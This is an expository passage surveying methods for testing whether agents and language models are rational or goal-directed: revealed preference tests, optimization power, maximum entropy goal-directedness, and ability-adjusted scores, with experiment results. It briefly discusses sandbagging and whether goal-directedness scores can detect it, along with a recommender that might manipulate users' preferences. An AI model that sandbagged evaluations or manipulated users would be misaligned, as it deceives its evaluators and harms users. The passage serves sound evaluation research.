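Power also depends on the kind of random consumer assumed. A test that easily detects completely random spending can miss partly random spending. *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests* (Hjertstrand, 2021) considers consumers who spend only part of their money at random. In the apples and bread example, a consumer who always spends $3 on each good and divides the other $6 at random violates GARP only one time in 36.

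Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, object that nobody knows whether an aimless consumer would choose uniformly. They instead propose a matched baseline that keeps the budgets fixed and shuffles the consumer's own choices among them, preserving the proportions in which the consumer bought the goods. If the consumer ignored prices, the real order should be no more consistent than a shuffled one.

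They measure consistency with the *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI). An index of 1 means no violations, apart from borderline cases, and lower values show how far the budgets would have to shrink for the violations to disappear. In the example above it is 0.75, since each rejected bundle cost $9 out of $12. Researchers often treat 0.90 or 0.95 as good enough, but Cherchye and colleagues point out that these cut-offs have little justification. Hal Varian, who suggested 0.95, admitted that his reasons were mostly sentimental. Comparing the index with its values for the shuffled data gives each consumer a cut-off based on chance.

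### Language models as consumers

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a test of this kind. In each run, the model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, with prices that varied from one time to the next. They did 100 runs for each of four kinds of choice: between two risky assets, between money now and money in a month, between itself and another person, and between meat and tomatoes.

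Chen and colleagues compared the results with two sorts of random chooser. One divided the points uniformly at random. They assembled the other by picking, for each budget, one of the choices GPT had actually made in its various runs. This table shows how many of each satisfied GARP:

| Choice | GPT-3.5 | Uniformly random | Assembled from GPT's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
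| Time | 89% | 0.1% | 73.7% |
| Sharing | 81% | 0.1% | 74.0% |
| Food | 92% | 0.1% | 91.5% |

The effect measured against uniform choice is between 81 and 95 percentage points. For the human participants in a parallel experiment, it was between 43 and 79 points.

The last column doesn't count against GPT. GPT made much the same choices in every run, so a mixture of its runs was about as consistent as any one of them. The mixtures weren't aimless, because they reflected whatever preferences GPT had. When Chen and colleagues instead mixed the choices of different people, who wanted different things, over 95% of the mixtures violated GARP.

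However, the consistency depended on how prices were worded. The original questions gave the return on each point, such as 0.8 dollars. When Chen and colleagues instead gave the number of points needed to return one dollar, such as 1.25, the average CCEI for sharing fell from 0.997 to 0.698, even though the prices were the same. Their figures imply that uniformly random choosers averaged about 0.72, so the model did no better than chance.

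Becker's random consumers provide a second check. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly purchases fell as prices rose, on a scale where −1 is a perfect response and 0 is none. GPT averaged between −0.95 and −0.99, and people between −0.67 and −0.83. A uniformly random consumer facing the same range of prices would average about −0.4 because of the budget alone. With the reworded prices, GPT's averages were −0.05 for risk, −0.12 for time, +0.27 for sharing and −0.50 for food. In every case except food, GPT responded to prices less than a random consumer would.

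GPT may have done well with the original wording by following a simple rule. The preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated for it are very close to those of someone who splits the points in proportion to the two returns in the question, for instance 80 and 20 when the returns are 0.8 and 0.2. This rule satisfies GARP perfectly, but a program could follow it by copying the ratio of the two numbers, without having any preferences.

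Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used the simulation method on 39 models. Each model was given up to 160 menus and picked one option from each. An option was a combination of answers to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, and each menu had 100 options. The menus forced the model to trade agreement with one statement against agreement with others. For each model, Seror generated 1,000 sets of random picks from the same menus and compared each set's CCEI with the model's.

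This baseline also accounts for several models that chose "Option 1" every time. Because the options were in random order, this amounted to choosing at random. Another model wrote that its answer was "just a random selection".

Two models beat at least 99% of their random counterparts, and five more beat at least 95%. If all 39 models had answered at random, about two would have passed at the 5% level, and the chance of seven or more passing would be about 0.3%, assuming the models' answers were independent. So at least some of the models were probably more consistent than chance can explain. But up to about two of the seven may have passed by luck, and we can't tell which from the test. The seven include Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The two passes at the 1% level are weaker evidence than they seem, since at least two of 39 random choosers would pass at that level about 6% of the time.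 Seror divided by 1,000 without adding the ones, but this hardly matters with so many draws.

Thirty models failed even at the 10% level. This doesn't show that they chose at random, because the menus contained only some of the possible answers and might often have left out the one that a model with firm preferences would have chosen.

These results may not carry over to other models or questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that findings of this kind vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites a study in which giving a model a persona, such as "economist", made it violate GARP considerably more often. Andrews also notes that GARP doesn't restrict the content of the utility function, so a model could satisfy it while pursuing a terrible objective.

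Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, ran a different test on two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They tested whether each model's choices could have come from a population in which everyone has a fixed ranking of the options but the rankings differ. This allows for models that answer differently from run to run. Both models failed, GPT-6 Luna by the larger margin. An agent that picks uniformly at random from every menu would pass, because its choices look exactly like those of a population in which every ranking is equally common. The test therefore has no power against uniformly random choice, and the two models' failure is evidence that they were not choosing that way.

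## Scoring behaviour against a stated goal or family of goals

Once a tester has stated a goal, the simplest way to score an outcome is by how rarely chance would do as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, expresses this in bits. The tester ranks the possible outcomes by how well they satisfy the goal, then finds the probability that a random draw would do at least as well as the agent did. *Optimization power* is minus the base-2 logarithm of this probability:

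optimization power = −log₂ P(a random draw does at least as well)

An outcome that chance would match half the time scores 1 bit, and one that chance would match a quarter of the time scores 2 bits. The score is a p-value on a logarithmic scale, so the common cut-off of 0.05 corresponds to about 4.3 bits. This scale is convenient because scores from independent trials add up. The mouse that finds the cheese ten times out of ten scores 1 bit for each trial and 10 bits in total.

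Suppose the goal in the four-ending example ranks R2 first, followed by R1, R3 and L. An agent that finishes at R2 scores 2 bits against random endings, because only one of the four endings is that good. It scores 2.58 bits against random actions, because an agent acting at random reaches R2 only one time in six. Finishing at R1 scores 1 bit against random endings and 1.58 bits against random actions, because two endings are at least that good. Finishing at L scores 0 bits against either baseline.

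### What counts as an outcome

With random endings, the score depends on how the tester divides up the outcomes. If the tester splits L into two endings, one with the light on and one with it off, R2 becomes one ending in five. Reaching it now scores 2.32 bits instead of 2, although the agent has done nothing different. If the tester splits R2 this way instead of L, two of the five endings are equally good, and the score drops to 1.32 bits.

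Random actions avoid this problem, because splitting an ending also splits its probability. But the score still depends on how the tester describes the actions. If the start has a second button that leads left, a random agent reaches R2 only one time in nine, so reaching it scores 3.17 bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. A commenter on the post objects that choosing this distribution is most of the problem, and gives the example of two buttons side by side, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. If the tester compares the results with all possible worlds, pressing the first button shows enormous optimization power, even though it is no harder than pressing the second. Comparing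 the agent with random button presses gives a more sensible answer of 1 bit, because half of all random presses would also bring about the best world.

Optimization power also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) give an example with three outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4, that are equally likely by default. An action that always leads to the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits. A gamble with equal chances of the worst and the best outcome scores 0.79 bits on average, although its expected value is 2 rather than 3. They looked for a measure that would fix this and listed six properties it should have, such as not changing when the tester rescales the values and always giving a higher score to a higher expected value. They proved that any measure with all six properties is the expected value, shifted and rescaled.

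Another problem is that optimization power compares a result only with chance. In an example from a comment on Yudkowsky's post, any agent with the goal would score at least 100 bits. A score of 10 bits is then evidence that the agent doesn't have the goal, even though chance would do as well only one time in 1,024. To know how strongly a result supports a goal, the tester also needs to know how likely an agent with that goal would be to produce it.

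### Predicting actions from a goal

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) compares predictions that assume the goal with predictions that assume uniformly random actions. Predictions that assume the goal are harder to make, since agents can pursue the same goal with different levels of skill. If the tester assumed perfect skill, any mistake would have a predicted probability of zero, so a single mistake would rule out the goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success possible in the environment and use the one that gives the best prediction.

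If a utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Many policies achieve this. A mouse could succeed 80% of the time wherever the cheese is, or 60% of the time when it is on the left and always when it is on the right. To assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does, MEG uses the policy with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the actions are. Here that is the policy that succeeds 80% of the time on both sides.

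For a single decision, the most random policy with a given expected utility always has the same form, known as a softmax:

P(action) = exp(β × U(action)) / Σ exp(β × U(a))

U(action) is the expected utility of the action, and the sum runs over every available action a. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. When β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β increases, the policy concentrates on the best actions, and when β is negative it prefers the worst ones. The mouse has two actions, with utilities +1 and −1, so its probability of moving towards the cheese is

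exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β))

This equals 0.8 when β is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The tester then calculates the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual moves. (With the sign reversed, this is the *cross-entropy*, a standard measure of prediction error in machine learning.) The model gives probability 0.8 to the moves towards the cheese, which make up 80% of the total, and 0.2 to the others:

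0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A model that predicts both directions with equal probability scores ln ½ = −0.69. MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A *nat* is like a bit but uses natural logarithms, so 1 bit is 0.69 nats.

No other value of β would give this mouse a higher score. A model that assigned a 90% probability to success would score only 0.15. For a mouse that always moves towards the cheese, the best model predicts every move with certainty, so its average logarithm is 0 and MEG is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, which matches the mouse's optimization power in each trial.

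If the 80% mouse makes ten moves and eight are towards the cheese, the total is 1.93 nats. Since exp(1.93) is about 6.9, the 80% mouse is about seven times as likely as a random mouse to make exactly these moves. The p-value for eight or more moves towards the cheese is 0.055, which makes the evidence seem stronger than it is.

### What changes the score and what doesn't

Multiplying the utilities by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to them, leaves MEG unchanged because β adjusts to compensate. This wasn't true of Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy framework, which MacDermott and colleagues adapted. If the tester fixes β at 1, a mouse that always goes to the cheese has an average logarithm of −0.13 with utilities of +1 and −1. With utilities of +2 and −2, the figure is −0.018, so the mouse appears more goal-directed even though doubling the utilities doesn't change what it wants.

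The multiplier can also be negative, so MEG treats maximising and minimising a utility function alike. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it. This makes sense if the aim is to rule out chance, since a mouse moving at random is as unlikely to avoid the cheese every time as to reach it every time. To tell the two apart, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than a random policy.

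MEG is never below zero, because the uniformly random policy is always one of the models the tester can choose. Its maximum is the logarithm of the number of available actions, summed over all decisions. An agent reaches the maximum if it follows the only optimal policy or the only worst one. An agent making twenty moves with four options each can score up to 27.7 nats, so 2 nats would be a low score for it, but a mouse making a single choice between two directions could not score that high. Scores from environments of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

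The tester may have only a sample of the agent's runs. MacDermott and colleagues say that averaging over the sample gives an unbiased estimate of MEG, but this is true only if the tester fixes β in advance. A mouse that tosses a coin has a true score of 0. After one trial, it has either reached the cheese or missed it, and an extreme value of β fits either result perfectly, so the estimate is always 0.69. With ten trials, the estimate still averages about 0.05. The tester can correct for this bias by scoring random agents in exactly the same way.

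### Calculating MEG when there are many steps

In an MDP, the value of an action depends partly on what the agent does afterwards, so the tester works backwards from the final step. At that step, the value of an action is its expected reward. At each earlier step, it is the expected reward plus the expectation of

(1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × value of each action at the next step)

For positive β, this is a smoothed maximum that also raises a state's value when the state has several good options. The tester puts these values into the softmax formula to get a policy.

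The tester then compares the average total reward of this policy with the agent's. The tester raises β if the agent collects more and lowers it if the agent collects less. The search can't get stuck on the wrong answer because prediction accuracy has only one peak as β varies. For an optimal agent, β grows without limit, but the score approaches a finite value.

The search ends when the model and the agent collect the same average reward. For a given goal and environment, MEG therefore depends on the agent's behaviour only through its average reward, and habits that don't help achieve the goal don't raise the score. The mouse that succeeds 60% of the time on the left and always on the right averages 80%, so it also scores 0.19, although its moves are easier to predict than those of the 80% mouse. A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, because it finds the cheese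 only half the time, as a coin-tossing mouse would.

In the four-ending example, an agent that always finishes at R2 gets the maximum score for the goal of reaching R2. It scores ln 2 for its first choice and ln 3 for its second, a total of 1.79 nats, or 2.58 bits, which equals its optimization power against random actions. (MEG requires the same number of decisions in every run, so the tester must add a second choice at L with three options that all leave the agent there.) If the stated goal is to reach any of the three endings on the right, the same behaviour scores only 0.69 nats, because the second choice no longer matters.

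### When the goal is unknown

Yudkowsky considers 30 coin tosses that produce a random-looking sequence and asks how we know that no mind wanted exactly that sequence. If one did, the result would have 30 bits of optimization power. He answers that attributing a goal has to save more bits in describing the outcome than it takes to describe the goal. Writing down the sequence takes 30 bits, so attributing this goal to the coin doesn't shorten the description of what happened.

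MacDermott and colleagues control the search for a goal differently, by having the tester first choose a family of utility functions. MEG is the highest score that any function in the family achieves. The family can contain every utility function over some variable the agent may care about. For example, a tester might suspect that a video recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, without knowing in which direction. The family would then contain all utility functions that depend on those preferences.

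If the variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can in effect only prefer getting it, prefer missing it, or not care. The first two preferences always give the same score, so the search adds nothing. For larger families, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network. Their algorithm adjusts the network and β together to improve the predictions, but it may not find the best solution, so the result is a lower bound on the true score.

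With this version, an agent in the four-ending example that always finishes at R2 scores 1.79, and one that always finishes at L scores 0.69. Any agent that consistently goes to a favourite ending gets one of these two scores, even if the favourite was drawn at random, so a high score is evidence against random actions but not against random goals. The agent at L scores lower because it had only one choice that mattered, not because it is less strongly directed towards its ending.

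The best-fitting goal may also be only a means to another goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the agent scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one, provided the family contains every utility function over each. For example, an agent working towards something next week must appear at least as goal-directed about the state of the world tomorrow. The tester therefore doesn't have to wait a week, but can't tell from MEG which of the two the agent ultimately wants.

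### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step there is a 30% chance that wind also pushes the agent up one square, so walking just below the cliff is risky. The goal square is worth +10, cliff squares are worth −10, and all others are worth −1.

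The first experiment used agents that followed the optimal policy but took a random action with probability ε. The table shows each agent's MEG for the environment's own reward function and for the best-fitting state-based reward function that the neural network found.

| ε | MEG, environment's reward | MEG, unknown reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
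| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, apart from a tiny rise at the end of the middle column. The fall in the unknown-reward score is reassuring because it shows that the network couldn't find a goal to fit every behaviour.

The middle column is surprisingly low even at the top. In the second experiment, a fully optimal agent with the original goal scored 37.8, so making one action in ten random seems to remove most of the score. This is probably because the softmax model predicts that an agent will make fewer mistakes where they would lose it more reward. These agents act randomly just as often at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else, and they lose a lot of reward as a result. A softmax agent that got equally little reward would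 behave much more randomly overall, so the model predicts these agents' actions badly even though they are optimal at least 90% of the time. A low score for a stated goal can therefore mean that the agent makes mistakes the model assigns low probability to.

In the second experiment, all the agents were optimal, but MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by extending the goal region from one square to as many as four.

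| Length of goal region | MEG, environment's reward | MEG, unknown reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the environment's reward falls by more than half as the region grows, although it rises slightly at the last step. That rise isn't due to random variation between runs, because the calculation for a known reward is deterministic.

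Success at an easier task is weaker evidence of goal-directedness because more policies succeed at it. If most routes across a grid lead to a goal region, reaching the region hardly distinguishes an agent that wants to be there from one that is wandering. MEG can give a different result from Hernández-Orallo's approach, which is based on how many *simple* policies do well. Suppose an agent has to move right 20 times in a row to reach a goal. A random agent would do this about once in a million attempts, so MEG would be high (13.9 nats). But "always move right" is about as simple as a policy can be, so the task is easy by Hernández-Orallo's standard.

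The unknown-reward score stays between 32 and 35 however large the goal region is. The optimal agent always heads for the nearest part of the region, so a reward function that covers only the nearest squares predicts its route much better than one that covers the whole region. Fewer policies do well at this narrower goal, so success provides more evidence. For the same reason, the agent that always finishes at R2 scores higher for the goal of reaching R2 than for reaching the right-hand side.

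However, MacDermott and colleagues didn't give the agent the narrower goal. The goal they gave it valued every square in the region equally, and the agent went to the nearest ones because they were convenient. Unknown-reward MEG correctly indicates that the agent's behaviour is far from random, but it can identify the wrong goal.

The top row of the table also shows that the search can miss the best-fitting reward. The environment's reward is a reward over states, so the best-fitting one should score at least 37.8, but the network averaged 34.3.

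### Choosing what to measure

If utility is defined over the agent's own actions, any deterministic policy can get the maximum score, because a utility function can be built to reward exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. Considering only the effects of actions rules out the most obvious of these made-to-order goals.

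If the tester leaves out something the agent cares about, the score will be too low. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for cheese but 0.69 for being on the left-hand side, so a tester who considered only cheese would conclude that it was aimless. The variables' level of detail matters too. A variable that records only whether the mouse got any cheese can't reveal a preference for one kind of cheese. A low score therefore means only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal.

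MEG also requires the tester to run other policies in the same environment, not just record what the agent did, because the softmax agents have to collect rewards there. This is easy in a grid with 40 squares, and MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop. It is much harder for an agent that sends emails to real people, unless the tester can build a good simulation of how they would reply. Even with a simulation, the calculation may take too long in environments with very many states, and MacDermott and colleagues haven't tested how serious this is.

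Other agents make the calculation even harder. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that compete for one piece of cheese and move at the same time. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the other's move depends on what it expects the first to do. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. MEG treats everything except the agent as part of a fixed environment. Methods from game theory can represent both mice, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

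### When the situation changes

MEG scores an agent only in the situations it encounters, so a small difference between two policies can lead to very different scores. Suppose two agents in the four-ending example would both choose R2 at the second choice, but one goes right at the start and the other goes left. With the goal unknown, the first scores 1.79 and the second 0.69. Their policies differ in just one state, but the second agent never reaches the second choice, so what it would do there doesn't count towards its score.

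The same limitation affects predictions about new situations. The mouse that always goes to the corner with the cheese has the same MEG for the cheese as for the corner until the tester moves the cheese. One of the scores may then drop to zero. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment in this way could separate an agent's real goals from those that happen to fit, but they leave this to future work.

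Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive limits on how precisely anyone could predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its past behaviour alone. The limits hold even if the tester can assume that the agent acts on an internal model of the world, partly because that model may be wrong. A mouse that runs to an empty corner may want to be in the corner, or may want cheese and wrongly believe it is there.

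Looking inside the agent might help separate these explanations. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, or *probes*, to read GPT-OSS-20B's internal activations as it moved around the text grid. They recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. A tester could use such a map to check whether an apparent mistake would make sense if the goal were where the model represents it. An agent may also represent the goal's position correctly but lack the skill to reach it. To account for this, Everitt and colleagues (2025) compare an agent's performance with what its own abilities would allow in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*.

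## Allowing for limited ability in language models

A beginner who loses every game of chess may want to win as much as a grandmaster. Results alone don't show whether a player is a beginner who is trying or a strong player who isn't. MEG has this problem because, for a stated goal, the only thing it measures about the agent's behaviour is the average reward earned. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how a tester could distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it.

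The problem is hard to avoid with language models, whose abilities are uneven. Arghal and colleagues first tried grids in which most cells stayed hidden until the agent came near them. Both GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking kept retracing their steps and heading into known dead ends. A random walker does the same, so a comparison with chance might have suggested that neither model was pursuing the goal. Arghal and colleagues thought it more likely that training had not prepared the models for this kind of maze, and they switched to grids with every cell visible.

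### The ability-adjusted score

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues measure a model's abilities separately, then work out how much of them it uses. Their score is

score = (A − B) / (C − B)

- A is the agent's average result.
- B is the average result of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random.
- C is the best average result that any policy with the agent's level of ability could achieve.

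In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, with every height in that range equally likely. If there are four blocks, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to build towers averaging 16.6 cm, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.6 − 15) = 0.75. If we compared it with a perfect builder instead, it would score (16.2 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.6, and part of the shortfall would be due to poor measuring.

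A model that averaged 16.6 cm would score 1, although its towers would still be shorter than the best possible. A model could average 15 cm, and so score 0, by stacking the first two blocks on the list. An average of 14.6 cm would score −0.25. A model that did this consistently would be choosing short blocks, perhaps because it had misunderstood the task or had the opposite goal. A score above 1 means the model did better than its measured abilities should allow, so the tester has probably underestimated them. Luck can also push the score above 1 when there are few runs.

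### The block-building tasks

Everitt and colleagues used four tasks, each with three, four or five blocks:

- **Information Gathering** is the two-block tower. The model doesn't know the heights, but it can measure any block as often as it likes. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.
- **Cognitive Effort** gives the model the heights and asks it to divide all the blocks into two towers, making the lower one as high as possible. The model only has to name its arrangement.
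- **Plan and Execute** is the same problem, but the model also has to build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and there is a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia appears in the reply as a distraction.
- **The Combined task** adds measuring to Plan and Execute.

They tested the abilities these tasks need one at a time. The model estimated the height of a single block, listed as many arrangements as it could, worked out the height of the lower tower in a given arrangement, picked the best arrangement from a list, and built an arrangement it was given. They then simulated an agent that made full use of these abilities. For Information Gathering, the simulation works like this:

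1. Take the block heights from one of the model's actual runs.
2. Add to each height an error drawn from those the model made when estimating a single block.
3. Choose the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record their true combined height.
4. For the baseline, record the combined height of two blocks chosen at random.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results.

The definition refers to random actions, but the simulation uses a random ending as its baseline. This assumes that an agent without a goal would still finish a tower. The simulated baseline is therefore harder to beat than random actions, which might take a very long time to produce two complete towers.

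### Scores and prompts

The eight models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Everitt and colleagues ran them in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies, so the results don't cover that kind of model.

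Most of the models fell short of 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the difference could be chance. An online comment on the study, *GDM paper*, reports scores above 0.95 for both models and above 0.7 for GPT-4, and concludes that the test is already too easy to show whether later models are more goal-directed.

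Much of the shortfall came from too little measuring. The models took fewer measurements per block when height was only one part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead with a poor arrangement anyway. A model that measured each block once would rank an 8 cm block above a 9 cm block about 20% of the time, compared with about 5% if it measured each block four times.

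The results for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o show why ability and its use need to be measured separately. Both models were almost perfect at building a given arrangement but no better than the other models at Plan and Execute, so they got lower goal-directedness scores. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got very high goal-directedness scores on it because they built about as well during that task as they did when building was tested alone.

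The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of persistence, where a tower kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model, at least in tasks with blocks.

Changing the prompt is a useful check because it leaves the model unchanged. Everitt and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash one prompt telling it to "really go for it" and another saying that its answer didn't matter. On the Information Gathering task, the first prompt improved its results and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its abilities allowed.

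Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tried a wider range of prompts on five models of about the same age, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Telling a model that a task was meaningless or futile reliably reduced the length and quality of its answers, as judged by another language model. Promises of money, threats and other encouragement had mixed effects. However, one of the discouraging prompts told the model there was "no point in trying hard", and a model that took this as an instruction would also do less.

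### Errors in the ability estimate

Underestimating a model's ability makes its score too high, and overestimating it makes the score too low. In the example above, the model could average 16.6 cm and scored 0.75. If the tester had estimated its ability at 16.3 cm, the score would have been 0.92, and at 16.9 cm it would have been 0.63.

The same error matters more for weak models. Suppose a model could beat the random baseline by at most 0.4 cm and actually beats it by 0.3 cm, which is also a score of 0.75. Underestimating the model's best by 0.3 cm would raise its score to 3. If a model's best is no better than random, the score is undefined.

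A model that makes little effort on the ability tests will seem less able than it is. If it measures each block only once in the ability test and the larger task, it will score about 1. Everitt and colleagues therefore have to assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. The same problem limits the score's use for detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), which *GDM paper* suggests. The score could detect a model that sandbags only on the full task, but not one that sandbags equally on its parts.

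Leaving out unfinished runs can also make the score too high. Everitt and colleagues excluded runs in which a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This was rare for the larger models. But if a smaller model did not finish because it wandered off task, excluding the run removes some of the best evidence against its goal-directedness.

Errors in the other direction arise when the full task needs an ability that the tests of its parts don't measure. One such ability might be handling a long conversation. Everitt and colleagues checked this by having the Gemini models do the parts one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall, although Gemini 1.5 Flash struggled with long conversations.

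The more serious objection is that combining the parts may be a separate ability. Everitt and colleagues report that the models nearly always had the right general approach, though all of them needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Evidence from newer systems suggests that combining the parts can fail even when each part works.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested seventeen fast systems that choose from a list of actions without writing out their reasoning, along with GPT-6.1 Sol, which does reason. They asked each system to choose the next action and, separately, to answer factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had worked. For the six most accurate systems, including GPT-6.1 Sol, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system answered every factual question correctly.

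Such errors could mean that the questions left out a fact the system needed, so Li and colleagues also generated situations in which the answers fully determined the right action. Some systems could read every fact from the history and choose perfectly when given only the facts. When they had to do both at once, their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points. A short program that applied the rule to the systems' own answers was correct 96% to 100% of the time.

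A score based on the separate parts would count this drop as a failure to use abilities the system has. But these fast systems answer in a single pass and have no obvious way of trying harder, so the drop is better explained by an inability to combine the parts. The models that Everitt and colleagues tested could have taken more measurements, and Gemini 1.5 Pro even generated text saying that it should. The number of measurements these models took is better evidence that they pursued the goal weakly than the score alone is.

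### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B, a 2025 model, with the shortest routes to the goal. Their grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from fully open (density 0) to mazes without loops (density 1). They made ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each. They limited each run to 1.5 times the number of steps in the shortest route. They used the model's "low" reasoning setting because with more reasoning it failed to finish on the hardest grids.

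On average, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. The table shows the effect of walls. Its last two columns use the map of the grid that Arghal and colleagues decoded from the model's internal activations.

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
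| 0 | 100% | 94.6% | no wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's accuracy. A bias such as one toward moving up therefore can't explain its success.

The experiments with keys also help separate ability from goals. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. Without a door, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so an inability to find the way does not explain its detours to the useless key. In the grid with two equally short routes, it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with a key present and 75.5% without one. Arghal and colleagues attribute this difference to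 the key, but with about a hundred pairs of runs it could easily be chance.

### What the decoded maps add

Arghal and colleagues used the decoded maps to check whether the model's mistakes made sense given the grid as the model represented it. Their main probe, a small neural network, identified each cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding. It was right about 70% of the time overall and 75.7% of the time on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 39.1% on those grids for a simpler linear probe. The neural probe's estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids, while a random guess would be off by about nine. After the model reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded map dropped from 75% to 60%.

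On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of its failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible for the more open grids, but the figure needs a comparison with chance, because some wrong moves will be optimal on an inaccurate map by luck. The tester could replace each wrong move with another wrong move chosen at random and count how often the replacement is optimal on the decoded map. In the densest mazes, where the figure is 37.4%, chance might explain most of it.

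The decoded map also seems to be a poor copy of whatever the model uses to choose its moves. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of the model's moves were optimal on the true grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. If the map captured the information behind the moves, at least as many of them should be optimal on the map as on the true grid. Arghal and colleagues got higher figures by considering up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal. But allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal, which would also raise the figures for a random walker.

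Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves from its activations. Using activations from just before the model acted, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Using activations from before the model reasoned, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do this 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because routes to a goal rarely double back. On an open grid, someone who knew only that the goal was up and to the right could guess between those two moves each time and get all five right about 3% of the time.

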